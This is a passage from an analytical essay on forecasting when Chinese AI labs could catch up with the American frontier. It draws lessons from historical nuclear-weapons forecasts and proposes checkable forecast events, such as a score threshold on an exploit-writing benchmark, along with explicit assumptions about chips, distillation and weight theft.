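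The ratios also combine several causes of error that may not apply to AI. The 1948 forecast was wrong because analysts misdated a reactor, underestimated the supply of uranium, missed the spies and expected slow work. Analysts can test Chinese models, so they are much less likely to misjudge the starting point. If an estimate already assumes that Chinese laboratories will work as fast as American ones, multiplying it by 0.23 would correct twice for the expectation of slow work. The ratios are even less useful when the frontier is moving, because the forecast may be that the rival will never catch up, which leaves no number of years to multiply.

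The historical cases are more useful for identifying what could produce the extreme results than for calculating an average. If the frontier stopped advancing, for China to match it in seven weeks, someone would probably have to steal the weights, or a Chinese laboratory would need to have a much better model that it had not released. Both are possible, and Parrack doubts that American laboratories are on course to keep out a determined state. For catching up to take three years, the chip shortage would have to be much more damaging than it has been so far, perhaps because distillation had been hiding its effects. A planner can look for evidence of each of these conditions.

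If American development stopped completely in late 2026, a reasonable central range for catch-up would therefore be about seven to 20 months. The low end is the full-speed estimate for matching public models, and the high end is the half-speed estimate for matching unreleased ones. Theft should be treated as a separate risk because it would depend on the security of American laboratories and hardly at all on the speed of Chinese ones.

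### Writing a forecast that someone can check

A forecaster should begin by replacing "China catches up in AI" with an event that a test can settle. One such event would be a Chinese model scoring at least 57 percent on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The forecast should also specify who runs the test and whether an unreleased model counts. If the worry is millions of copies working in an economy or an army, the event should also cover compute, since a country can match a model long before it can run that many copies. Parrack thinks the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI as China even if their models were equally good.

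A forecast of AI catch-up should give probabilities for several dates, as Tetlock's forecasters did for nuclear weapons, and leave some chance that the rival never catches up. A single most probable date would not tell readers how likely an earlier one is, which was the problem with the CIA's 1948 memo on the Soviet bomb.

A forecast also needs to state its assumptions about the follower's resources and the priority it gives to catching up. For AI, these include how many advanced chips China can buy, smuggle or make, whether its laboratories can still distil American models, and whether its government has begun a crash programme. The forecast should also state how fast it assumes American laboratories will advance. Readers can then revise the date themselves if one of these assumptions changes. Groves stated his assumptions in September 1945, and his forecast for the case of a major Soviet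 effort was off by only about a year.

A forecast date that keeps being postponed, as the date for an Iranian bomb was, also needs checking. In AI, the relevant figure is China's average lag of seven months behind the American frontier. Someone who had predicted each year since 2023 that China would reach that frontier in seven months would have been roughly right every time if they meant the frontier on the day of the forecast, but wrong every time if they meant the frontier seven months later.
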